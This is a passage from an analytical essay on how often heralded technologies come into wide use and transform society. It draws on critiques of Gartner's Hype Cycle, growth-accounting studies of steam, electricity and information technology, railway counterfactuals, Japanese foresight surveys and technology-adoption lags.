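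The curve also combines two theories, according to Steinert and Leifer's *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010). One is that expectations surge and collapse, and the other is that technologies improve or spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If newspapers lose interest in a product while its sales keep growing, an analyst has to decide whether it is in the trough. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* reports that Gartner considers stock market activity, media mentions and clients' enquiries. Steinert and Leifer wanted Gartner to adopt a mathematical model so that it could position entries quantitatively.

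### Following entries from year to year

Steinert and Leifer examined 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. They compared three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that run on gasified coal) with counts of news articles and internet searches, and strongly criticized Gartner's method as a result. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, then looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies there too. They suggest keeping the idea that expectations can peak, fall and recover, but not necessarily Gartner's model of it. Both studies test whether the curve is sound and do not give a general rate of success.

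The investor Michael Mullany came closer to a tally in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which he wrote after a quick search turned up no earlier retrospective. Despite the title, his main analysis covers the 17 emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* reproduces the passage in which he explains this.

More than 200 technologies appeared on those charts. Mullany names only four that Gartner spotted early and then moved along the curve more or less in order: cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink. About 50 appeared for only one year. He concludes that the median technology doesn't follow the cycle, and that people believe in it because they remember the successes and unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were.

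Four of the 200 technologies, or 2 percent, passed Mullany's test. This is not a success rate, because a technology also fails the test if it came into wide use without a slump or if Gartner noticed it late. Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006, already on the "slope of enlightenment".

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extends Mullany's work with Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and a trough of despondency to widespread adoption. Six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover.

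These figures allow a rough estimate of what happened to the rest. If six in ten technologies that enter the trough never leave it, four in ten do. If all of those go on to wide use and make up a fifth of all technologies, half of all technologies must have entered the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). About 30 percent of the total then rose, fell and stayed down, 20 percent completed the cycle, and 50 percent never had the slump. The Economist says that lots of technologies became widely used without a slump, but doesn't say how many. The share that reached wide use could therefore be anywhere from 20 percent, if none of that half succeeded, to 70 percent, if all of it did.

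The estimates are also uncertain. The Economist writes "maybe a fifth" and quotes the management scholar Ethan Mollick's warning that little can be said definitively from "vibe-based data". Some technologies that hadn't risen from the trough by 2024 may still do so, which makes them censored cases. The Economist doesn't explain how it classified them, or what it did with entries that had left the charts.

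Mullany and The Economist both read the same charts carefully but disagree about cloud computing. Mullany counts it among the rare technologies that completed the cycle, while The Economist says it went "from zero to hero in a pretty straight line", with neither euphoria nor a bust. Mullany was following Gartner's placements, which did move cloud computing through the trough, whereas The Economist seems to have had the business itself in mind. They also differ on 3D printing, which Mullany counts as having completed the cycle, while The Economist mentions the printer in every home as a craze that hasn't come back. They may mean different products, since factories use 3D printers far more than households do.

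*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) attributes a much more favorable result to Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen's *Picking the ICT technology winners* (2020), which studied 151 technologies using Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017. According to the 2025 paper, that study showed that most of the technologies pass through all five stages before they win wide acceptance.

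That finding is hard to accept as a success rate. Those charts could show the full cycle only for technologies that went from trigger to plateau within nine years. Mark Raskino of Gartner told the Irish Times that cycles last 10 to 30 years, and that customer-relationship software took about 20. If he is right, hardly any of the 151 could have finished in time. Perhaps most entries moved in the expected direction while they were on the chart, but that doesn't establish how many people ended up using them. The Economist's count is still the best available.

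### Entries that disappear

Most technologies eventually leave the Hype Cycle chart, either because they have matured or because they have failed. A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* confirmed that technologies do leave it. For those that mature, Gartner's guide *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003) has a section on what comes after the plateau. Gerard notes that by 2018 Gartner had a label, "obsolete before plateau", for technologies that it expects to fail in the market or lose to a rival.

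An entry can also disappear because Gartner renames it or folds it into something broader. Big data was heading into the trough on the 2014 chart and was missing from the 2015 one because Gartner thought it had become part of many other technologies. Counting its disappearance as a failure would have been badly wrong.

Generative AI left Gartner's emerging-technologies chart and later returned. It first appeared there in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Gartner seems to have dropped it from the 2022 edition, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT (BigDATAwire, 2025). In 2023 it was at the top of Gartner's separate chart for artificial intelligence. A tally made in the autumn of 2022 would have counted it among the technologies that had vanished.

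Even when an entry stays on the chart, the technology it refers to may change. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that cloud AI services moved backwards in a year, from the slope of enlightenment to the trough of disillusionment, which the curve doesn't allow for. Gartner attributed this to the many services based on generative AI that had come to market. The name now covered newer products with problems of their own, so the older services may not have got any worse.

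A small invented example shows what these choices do to a rate. Suppose that a chart from 2010 had 20 technologies. By 2025, four had reached the plateau, two were still on the way, and 14 had vanished. Someone who tracked down the 14 would find that:

- five had failed;
- three had come into wide use after Gartner stopped listing them;
- four had continued under new names, and two of those had come into wide use;
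- two had merged into a single broader entry, which had come into wide use.

| How a scorer treats the 14 | Calculation | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them all as failures | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Leaves them out as unknown | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Assumes they all matured | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Traces each, but gives the merged pair no credit | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Traces each, and counts the merged pair as two successes | 11 of 20 | 55% |

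Tracing each technology is the only defensible method here, but it is slow, requires the scorer to decide when a new name means a new technology, and still leaves a gap of ten points. Scoring choices matter about as much on the real charts. Mullany found about 50 entries, about a quarter of his total, in only one edition, so counting them all as successes rather than failures would change the rate by about 25 points.

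### Whether the chart is a forecast

Gartner can reply that such tallies miss the point, because the chart is a guide to when a company should invest. Gartner tells clients to use it to learn about a technology's promise in light of their own industry and appetite for risk. A bold company might invest early, while a cautious one might wait for others to find the problems. On this view, the failure of some technologies doesn't discredit the chart, and Gartner says that some innovations "fall off along the way".

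This defence has some merit. A client who learned from the curve not to buy at the peak would have saved money on the technologies that failed, and often on those that succeeded. Waiting until a technology has clearly begun to recover is also sensible, even if most never do.

The advice is much worse for anyone who buys in the trough, expecting the rise that comes next on the curve. At The Economist's rate, only four in ten such purchases would recover. An investor who put equal sums into every technology in the trough and lost everything on the other six would need the four winners to return two and a half times what was invested in them to break even. Gerard also points out that the trough is where evidence of a technology's worth is missing.

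A guide to timing also has to make forecasts. Gartner's charts estimate how long each entry will take to reach the plateau. In September 2025, for example, Gartner gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) two to five years, a forecast that readers can check in 2030. Earlier placements were sometimes far off. Mullany observes that the 1995 chart showed speech recognition as nearly mature, but it took decades longer. Gartner's general guidance on timing is also inconsistent. According to its website, an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle, while Raskino puts it at 10 to 30. Five years without success would therefore be a bad sign only if the website's figure is right.

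Gartner's analysts have sometimes made bolder claims for the model. According to the review *A model for picking technology winners?*, Fenn and Raskino claim that their 2008 book on the Hype Cycle offers managers a proven way to anticipate the future of innovation in their industry. Gartner's intentions, like those of the organizers of Japan's surveys, are irrelevant to a base rate.

### Growth markets in the business press

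Market forecasts are easier to check than entries on a chart, because an assessor can find out whether a product sold even if the forecaster never mentioned it again. In *Growth Market Forecasting Revisited* (1986), Steven Schnaars and Conrad Berenson reviewed about 90 markets that American business publications had forecast in the 1960s and 1970s to grow fast, and found that roughly half had done so.

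That is close to Albright's 45 percent for Kahn and Wiener's list, and far above the 10 percent of the magazine's early picks that passed Funk's sales threshold, which is much harder to meet. Growth forecasts are also often about something already on sale, so they don't have to predict whether it will arrive. But the newest forecasts were less than ten years old when Schnaars and Berenson judged them, so some of the misses may only have been late.

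Schnaars later wrote *Megamistakes* (1989), about forecasts of this kind that went badly wrong. He argues that most of them failed because forecasters were too excited about a technology and gave too little thought to its intended buyers. Because the book focuses on failed forecasts, it can't establish how common they are and is more useful for explaining why they failed.

AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and a camera, fits the explanation well. The company began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970 and expected very large sales, but few customers thought seeing the other person was worth the price. Video calls became routine only decades later, on computers and phones that people had bought for other reasons.

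Schnaars's emphasis on customers seems to conflict with Japan's surveys, where the panels most often blamed technical difficulty. The difference is probably due to what each group chose to forecast. Japan's experts included many things that nobody yet knew how to make, such as an HIV vaccine, while business magazines tend to write about products that a company is preparing to sell. By that stage engineers have solved many of the technical problems, but it is still uncertain whether anyone wants the product.

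## Of the technologies that arrived, how many transformed society?

The tallies so far measure arrival, wide use or sales. Albright's panel didn't measure importance either, because it rated the forecasts rather than the technologies. Its best label, according to Muehlhauser, was "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized", so a trivial gadget could earn it if hardly anyone had expected the gadget to arrive.

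To find out how many of the technologies that arrived also transformed society, someone has to grade them again by a different standard. Economic historians have several, and they produce different rankings.

### Catalogues of general-purpose technologies

The simplest method is to rely on historians' judgment. A general-purpose technology starts with much room for improvement, becomes widely used, serves many purposes, and leads to changes in other technologies and industries. Electricity is the usual example. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 such technologies in history. Ten of them, from the domestication of plants to printing, came before the Industrial Revolution. Seven came in the twentieth century: the automobile, the airplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet and biotechnology.

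At a rate of seven per century, about 2.3 general-purpose technologies would arrive in the 33 years that Kahn and Wiener's list covered. So even a forecaster with perfect foresight could have put only two or three of them on a list of 100, if each took up one entry.

The catalogue depends on its compilers' judgment. Three of the 24 entries (the factory system, mass production and lean production) are ways of organizing work. Nanotechnology had transformed very little by 2005, so Lipsey and his colleagues must have included it largely as a forecast. Historians also disagree about nuclear energy. The economist Vernon Ruttan counted it as a general-purpose technology, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, say most scholars do not.

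### Growth accounting

Economists can instead estimate how much a technology added to productivity. They divide the growth of labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) between two sources. Workers can have more equipment, or the economy can get more out of the same labour and equipment. Economists call the second source total factor productivity. A single technology gets credit for its part of each:

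contribution = (its equipment's share of national income × growth of that equipment per worker) + (its industry's output relative to GDP × growth of that industry's efficiency)

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applies this method to Britain. Between 1850 and 1870, stationary steam engines earned about 1.2 percent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. The falling cost of steam power added another 0.06 and railways added 0.26, for a total of 0.38. Steam's contribution was no higher in any other period the paper covers, and between 1800 and 1830 it was only 0.02.

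Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, compare steam with electricity and with information and communications technology:

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers |
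| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| Information technology (US) | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

Compounded, these figures amount to a rise in British labour productivity of about 28 percent from steam between 1830 and 1910, and a rise in American labour productivity of about 42 percent from information technology in less than half the time. Part of the difference comes from American price statistics, which adjust for the improving quality of computers. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to the figure for information technology. Even without the adjustment, information technology would have contributed about 0.5 points a year in 1974–90, more than steam at its peak.

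On these figures, steam contributed little to British productivity growth during the period people most associate with it. Labour productivity grew by about 0.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam supplied about a fifteenth of that. Steam's reputation may be inflated, and Crafts thinks it is a mistake to explain nineteenth-century British growth mainly by steam.

But the method may also miss what was important about the period. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), Crafts argues that the essence of the first industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention" and not rapid short-run productivity growth. An estimate of what steam engines added each year can't measure a change in how people invent.

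Growth accounting leaves out other effects too. The two figures for electricity in the 1920s differ because the higher one includes the gains from redesigning factories. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could build lighter, single-storey plants and arrange the machines as they liked. Economists have no agreed way of measuring such spillovers, and most of the other figures exclude them. Growth accounting also barely counts benefits that people don't pay much for. A cheap drug that cures pneumonia adds little to GDP even if it saves many lives.

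### What America would have lost without railways

Crafts also warns that his calculation doesn't show how much faster productivity grew because of a technology, since people would have invested in something else without that technology. The economist Robert Fogel tried to allow for this in his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth* by estimating what the United States would have lost in 1890 if nobody had invented railways.

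Without railways, goods would have gone by canal, river and wagon. Wagons were expensive, so Fogel concluded that farming would have been profitable only within about 40 miles of a navigable waterway. According to National Review, however, 76 percent of the farmland in 1890 lay within that distance. Fogel then estimated the *social saving* of the railways, which is the extra cost of moving the same goods without them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* reports that it came to at most 5 percent of gross national product. An economy growing by 3 percent a year makes that up in less than two years.

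Later research makes railways look more important. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and compared changes in each county's access to markets with changes in its land values. They estimate that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 64 percent. Building more canals where feasible would have recovered only 13 percent of the loss, and improving country roads 20 percent. The 64 percent isn't directly comparable with Fogel's 5 percent, because the first is a share of farmland value and the second is a share of the whole economy's annual output.

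In *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg studied factories and found that railways brought much larger gains to the whole economy than earlier studies had estimated. Their estimate is larger mainly because they didn't assume that labour and capital were already in their best uses. If an extra worker in some county would produce more than he costs, a railway that draws workers there raises national output by more than it saves on freight.

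Fogel's method is the hardest of these tests to pass because a technology gets credit only for its advantage over the best substitute, so even one that everybody uses can fail. Estimates for railways have changed a great deal over half a century of research, so any grading of the minor technologies on a futurist's list will be rough.

### Levels of transformation

Whether a technology transformed society also depends on how large a change counts as transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels for AI, defined by a technology's potential. We can also use these levels to sort past technologies by their actual effects.

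| Level | What changes | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, usually with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress and well-being themselves, to a radical degree | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

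At every level the change must be *practically irreversible*, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. This condition doesn't exclude much by itself, so whether a change qualifies depends mostly on its breadth and size. The QWERTY keyboard, for example, has lasted since the 1870s and would be very hard to replace, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note, but few people would say that it transformed anything.

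Despite its name, *transformative AI* belongs on the third level, not the one called "transformative", because the term usually means AI whose effects would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguishes general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones.

Even the comparison with the industrial revolution can be ambiguous. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) links steam, electricity and information technology to a first, second and third industrial revolution. If all three count, an AI as important as electricity would be comparable to an industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reserve their third level for larger changes. They regard the original industrial revolution as the start of self-sustaining growth, and find no clear evidence that any technology has caused change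 on that scale by itself.

### Sorting the hits of 1967

Albright's panel judged that about 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations had arrived. The four with the best ratings can be graded by what they had changed by 2026, though these grades are a matter of judgment.

| Entry | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pervasive business use of computers | Transformative | Nearly every industry depends on them, and the productivity gains were large |
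| Inexpensive, high-capacity communication | Transformative | It made the internet possible, which changed work, trade, politics and private life |
| Multiple applications for lasers | Narrowly transformative, or higher | Lasers changed surgery and manufacturing, and they send the signals through optical fibre |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to homes | None, or narrowly transformative | They brought more channels to more places, but cable and the internet can do much the same |

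The grade for lasers depends on whether we should credit them with part of the internet's effect on society. Satellite broadcasting would probably fail Fogel's test because it has good substitutes.

That leaves about 41 hits. If computers and communication supplied 10 to 25 of the list's entries and 80 percent of them came true, that field produced between 8 and 20 of the hits. In the catalogue by Lipsey and his colleagues, most of these would count as uses of the computer or the internet, which the table already covers. Outside that field, the catalogue's only new technologies from the late twentieth century are lean production (a way of running factories) and biotechnology. On a generous view, biotechnology could add one more transformative hit.

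Two to four of the 45 hits were therefore transformative, which is about 4 to 9 percent of the hits and 2 to 4 percent of the whole list. The lower figures count only computers and communication, and the upper ones add lasers and biotechnology.

The number of hits that were at least narrowly transformative is much less certain because it depends on how much change is required. Most of the 45 could qualify if any lasting change in one industry is enough, but perhaps only a handful would if the change must be as great as the effect of nuclear weapons on war.

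None of the hits was radically transformative. If one had been, growth should have risen sharply, and it didn't. Crafts and Woltjer report that American total factor productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year between 1960 and 1973, 0.5 percent between 1973 and 1989, and 1.0 percent between 1989 and 2000. Changes in growth have many causes, but these figures don't look like the start of a new industrial revolution.

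### Counting technologies together

One objection is that this method credits too few technologies. The internet needed cheap computers, lasers, optical fibre and a lot of software, and none of these would have been enough alone. If many modest technologies transform society together, counting them one at a time understates how often heralded technologies are transformative.

Growth accounting offers some support for this. Crafts and Woltjer cite an estimate that 38 percent of total factor productivity growth in the United States between 1899 and 1941 came from industries that embodied four clusters of great inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, and communication and entertainment. The other 62 percent came from the rest of the economy, and much of that could have come from modest improvements.

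But the 62 percent doesn't measure what modest technologies achieved. It covers the rest of the economy, including shops that used electric light and delivery trucks, so some of that growth probably came from great inventions. Total factor productivity also rises when firms grow larger or waste less, even without new technology. And the split varies between periods. In Britain between 1780 and 1860, the few sectors that modernized produced 29 percent of output but 65 percent of the growth.

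The objection is still right that several technologies usually produce a transformation together, and accounting for this can change the rate a great deal. If every hit in computers and communication gets credit for the transformation it belonged to, between 8 and 20 of the 45 hits were transformative, or 18 to 44 percent. However, this method counts one transformation up to twenty times.

It also groups only the successes. Kahn and Wiener's failures came in clusters too, since several depended on the same assumption about growth. A fair joint count should group the whole list. Albright sorted the 100 entries into nine fields, and one, computers and communication, clearly transformed society. That is 11 percent, or 22 percent if the field of biotechnology and agriculture also counts. Nine fields are too few to give a reliable rate, but the grouped figure is well above the 2 to 4 percent for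 single entries and well below 44 percent.

The count of individual entries suits a claim that a particular device will transform society, while the grouped count is a closer match for a claim about a whole field. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI may be such a field, because it is arguably a method that leads to a cluster of technologies such as language processing, computer vision and robotics.

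### Had anyone heralded the technologies that did transform society?

The question can also be reversed. A list with few transformative entries might still have named most of the technologies that later proved transformative.

Whether forecasters predicted the internet depends on what counts as predicting it. *Taking apart the roads ahead* argues that hardly anyone foresaw its spectacular growth, including the people who used its predecessor, the ARPANET, in the 1970s. Bill Gates had to rewrite his book *The Road Ahead* in 1996, a year after it came out, because he hadn't expected interest in the internet to surge. But several forecasters had described much of what the internet would do. Kahn and Wiener expected cheap, high-capacity communication, and Japan's early surveys included topics on network services.

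In *Toward the Year 2018*, a book of predictions that the Foreign Policy Association published in 1968, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs wrote about sending pictures and text and operating computers from a distance. Reviewing the book fifty years later, the historian Jill Lepore concluded that most of the machines people expected did get invented, but that most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018). Forecasters thus foresaw the internet as a machine but largely missed how it would change society.

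The shipping container was heralded much less, probably because a steel box didn't look like a future wonder. In April 1956 the trucking owner Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Containers eventually cut the cost of loading ships so much that factories could buy parts from almost anywhere. Kahn and Wiener mentioned container ships as one example in an entry on water transport, but by then ships had been carrying McLean's containers for eleven years.

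Antibiotics fall somewhere in between. Doctors had hoped for decades for drugs that would kill germs without harming the patient, but few people heralded penicillin, the most famous drug to do so. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and he suggested the next year that it might be useful as an antiseptic. Few people followed this up until a team at Oxford tested penicillin on infected mice in 1940.

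Three cases can't establish a rate, and these three are well known partly because they were surprises. The airplane would have given the opposite impression, since people had been predicting flying machines for centuries. Even if forecasters had named all seven of the twentieth century's general-purpose technologies in advance, we could infer little about the chances of any one technology on their lists, because they also named thousands of others.

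## How late do heralded technologies come?

A technology can arrive later than experts predicted, or it can arrive on time and then take decades to come into wide use. Someone who scores a list of heralded technologies too early counts both kinds of late technology as failures.

### Topics that kept moving

The organizers of Japan's surveys asked about some technologies repeatedly, so we can trace how the expected dates changed. Yokoo lists the dates for several, including a way to stop cancer from spreading and a system for controlling city traffic.

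| Survey | Preventing metastasis | Years ahead | City traffic control | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | – | 1983 | 12 |
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 | 1996 | 19 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 | 1997 | 15 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 | 1998 | 11 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 | 2003 | 11 |
| 2010 | 2023 | 13 | – | – |

Three of the surveys have two dates for metastasis because experts in medicine and in life science both answered the question. The expected date moved from 1993 in the 1977 survey to 2023 in the 2010 survey, so after 33 years of research the goal seemed only three years closer. This comparison understates the delay, because the 1993 date was for practical use and the 2023 date was only for developing a drug. The experts surveyed in 2010 expected general clinical use in 2032, 39 years later than those surveyed in 1977 had expected practical use.

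Whether the forecast for 2023 came true depends on how one reads it. Drugs given after surgery make some cancers less likely to spread, but no drug prevents metastasis in general.

The date for traffic control slipped by 13 years between the first two surveys and by only seven over the next three. The organizers were also changing the question, so the smaller slip may not show progress. Until 2001 the topics were mainly about measuring traffic and controlling its flow. The 2005 topic was about managing the demand for travel. By 2010 the organizers had split the subject into separate topics, such as working at home and automated driving on expressways, and no longer asked for a date for the original system.

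Forecasts also slipped for large solar cells made of amorphous silicon that convert more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity. Experts expected the cells in 1998, then in 2004, and then, according to NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), in 2020. In 2010 the survey's organizers stopped specifying the material. Panels made of ordinary crystalline silicon have since passed 20 percent and become cheap, largely meeting the need.

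These cases can't show how late a typical topic is, because a topic that has come true seldom needs to be asked about again, so the ones that recur for decades are mostly late. One exception is emergency medical care, which Yokoo says Japan had largely achieved but which still appeared in the 2010 survey because society's needs had changed.

Experts also tend to choose later dates once they see other people's answers. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the two rounds of the tenth survey. The median date for technical realization moved later for 22 percent of topics and earlier for 6 percent. The usual postponement was two or three years, which is small compared with the slippage on metastasis. Yokoo and Koshiba conclude that the first answers were slightly optimistic. Fewer than half of the experts answered the second round, but the dates also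 shifted among people who answered both rounds.

### Topics that came early

Some technologies arrive earlier than forecast. Panels that assessed the Japanese surveys about 20 years later judged that 20 to 30 percent of the topics forecast for a still later year had already come at least partly true. Many of these were in the life sciences, but only one or two of the fifth survey's long-range topics in energy and space had come early.

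The figure of 20 to 30 percent includes partly realized topics, and very little progress could be enough to count, as with the topic on artificial intelligence that mimics the brain. But some technologies clearly arrived early. In the 2005 survey, experts expected a method for turning ordinary body cells back into stem cells to come into use in 2029, 13.6 years after it became technically possible. This implies that they expected the method itself in about 2015. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto announced it for mouse cells in 2006 and for human cells in 2007.

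Later forecasts were not always better than earlier ones. In 1971, experts expected researchers to be able to clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, and a team reported cloning mice that way in 1998. Experts in 1997 were much further off. Just before the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, they predicted livestock cloning for 2015.

NISTEP did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, so nobody can calculate an average delay from its data. An average covering only the topics that had arrived would be misleading anyway, because it would leave out cases such as metastasis, where the delay is still growing.

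### How factories took up electricity

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of the second kind of delay, between a technology's arrival and its wide use. In 1990, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly while microelectronics, lasers and fiber optics were spreading. David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

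Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations soon after. But *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites David's figures for 1900, when only 3 percent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories.

At the time, a typical factory ran on one large steam engine, which turned long shafts. Belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, owners therefore arranged their factories on many floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed.

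Factories changed over to electricity in roughly three steps:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel and changed little else.
2. They gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, so that one part of the factory could run while another stood idle.
3. They put a motor on every machine, removed the shafts and redesigned the factory.

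Most of the gains came from the third step, which often required a new building. Owners whose old factories still worked had little reason to tear them down, so the new layout spread slowly, as firms built new plants. Cheaper electricity from central power stations also helped. By the early 1920s, about four decades after the first stations opened, electric motors supplied slightly more than half of the mechanical power used in factories. Manufacturing productivity rose quickly only then, and David attributes about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

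David's account explains well why a technology can work for decades before it changes an economy. But he chose a technology that succeeded, and one that never caught on could have had the same 5 percent share after 20 years. The delay also isn't always 40 years. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, David stresses that such transitions depend on circumstances and earlier choices.

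### Why measured productivity might fall first

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a major new technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Firms that adopt it put a lot of effort into new routines and training, which are valuable but which official statistics mostly don't count as output.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a week. Ten of them then spend a year working out how to use a new machine, and output falls to 90 units. Statisticians still count 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. When the ten return to production and the firm makes 115 units, measured productivity rises by 28 percent (115 ÷ 90), although the firm makes only 15 percent more than it did originally. The statistics therefore understate the firm's progress while the ten are learning to use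 the machine and overstate it when they return to production.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate this hidden investment by comparing firms' stock market values with the value of the equipment they own. When they count the hidden investment tied to computers and software, they find that American total factor productivity was about 16 percent higher by the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. The estimate depends on share prices, which can reflect investors' enthusiasm as well as the value of new routines.

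The accounting is sound, but a dip in measured productivity is poor evidence that a transformation is coming. The same dip can occur when workers spend a year on a machine that turns out to be useless. Stock prices could in principle distinguish the two cases, but only if investors judged the technology correctly before anyone else did.

American productivity grew slowly from the early 1970s, as computers spread, and faster in the late 1990s. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because the oil shocks could also explain part of the slowdown. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends David's comparison against critics who thought electrification and computers had little in common. It also argues that rival explanations for the slowdown can be true together, since a major transition is likely to produce several such effects. If so, we can't tell from slow growth which of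 these effects occurred.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. In a 2008 version of the paper, the figure was 47 years.

What they call an adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. It does not include the further time before most people there use it. Since few countries recorded when they first used a technology, economists estimate the date from how its use later grew. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, explain the method with an equation that, in simplified form, is

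ln(use) = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *v* − *D*)

Here *t* is the year, *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the lag. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so the bend in the curve shows roughly when use began. *a* represents how intensively the country uses the technology. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) describes a late arrival as a sideways shift of a common curve and less intensive use as a downward shift.

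Fink and his colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 31 technologies and 139 countries. Their average lag is 41 years. These are some of the results:

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
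| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Adding the average lag of 41 years to an invention date would usually give too late a forecast for a rich country, because the average includes many poor countries, which usually adopt much later. Lags also depend more on the technology than on the country, with differences between technologies alone accounting for 58 percent of the variation and differences between countries alone accounting for 28 percent.

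All 31 technologies eventually spread widely, because Fink and his colleagues left out those that hadn't. The 41-year figure therefore applies only to successes and can't be used to estimate how likely a technology is to spread.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than old ones, and Fink and colleagues agree. In their data, the adoption lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later a technology was invented, which compounds to a fall of two thirds over a century, or about half for rich countries. They write in their summary that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, but their table gives averages of only 7 years for 3G networks and 2 for 4G.

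There are several reasons to doubt the shortest lags. Fink and his colleagues count 4G from the year when a company first sold it, but solar power from the year when Bell Labs made a silicon cell. Counting 4G from the first laboratory work would make its lag longer. Their figures for mobile networks also measure how many people live within range of a signal, which can rise quickly when companies upgrade equipment on existing towers. The estimates are also imprecise. The method allows estimated adoption dates up to ten years before a technology's invention, and some countries have negative lags for 4G.

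The choice of technologies also favors short lags for recent inventions. The data end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 can be included only if it spread widely within 14 years. One that will take 40 years is missing, whereas an 1880 invention that took as long is included.

This can't explain the whole decline. Ships, telephones and cars have had more than a century to spread, yet the lag for cars is far shorter than the lag for ships. When Fink and his colleagues leave out everything invented since 1990, the lag still shortens by 0.9 percent with each later year of invention. The long decline is therefore probably real, but the evidence for the very fast recent decline comes from just three generations of mobile networks.

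Even the long decline doesn't apply to every technology. Fink and his colleagues date personal computers, mobile phones and electric cars to the same year, yet electric cars took more than twice as long as the other two to reach the average country.

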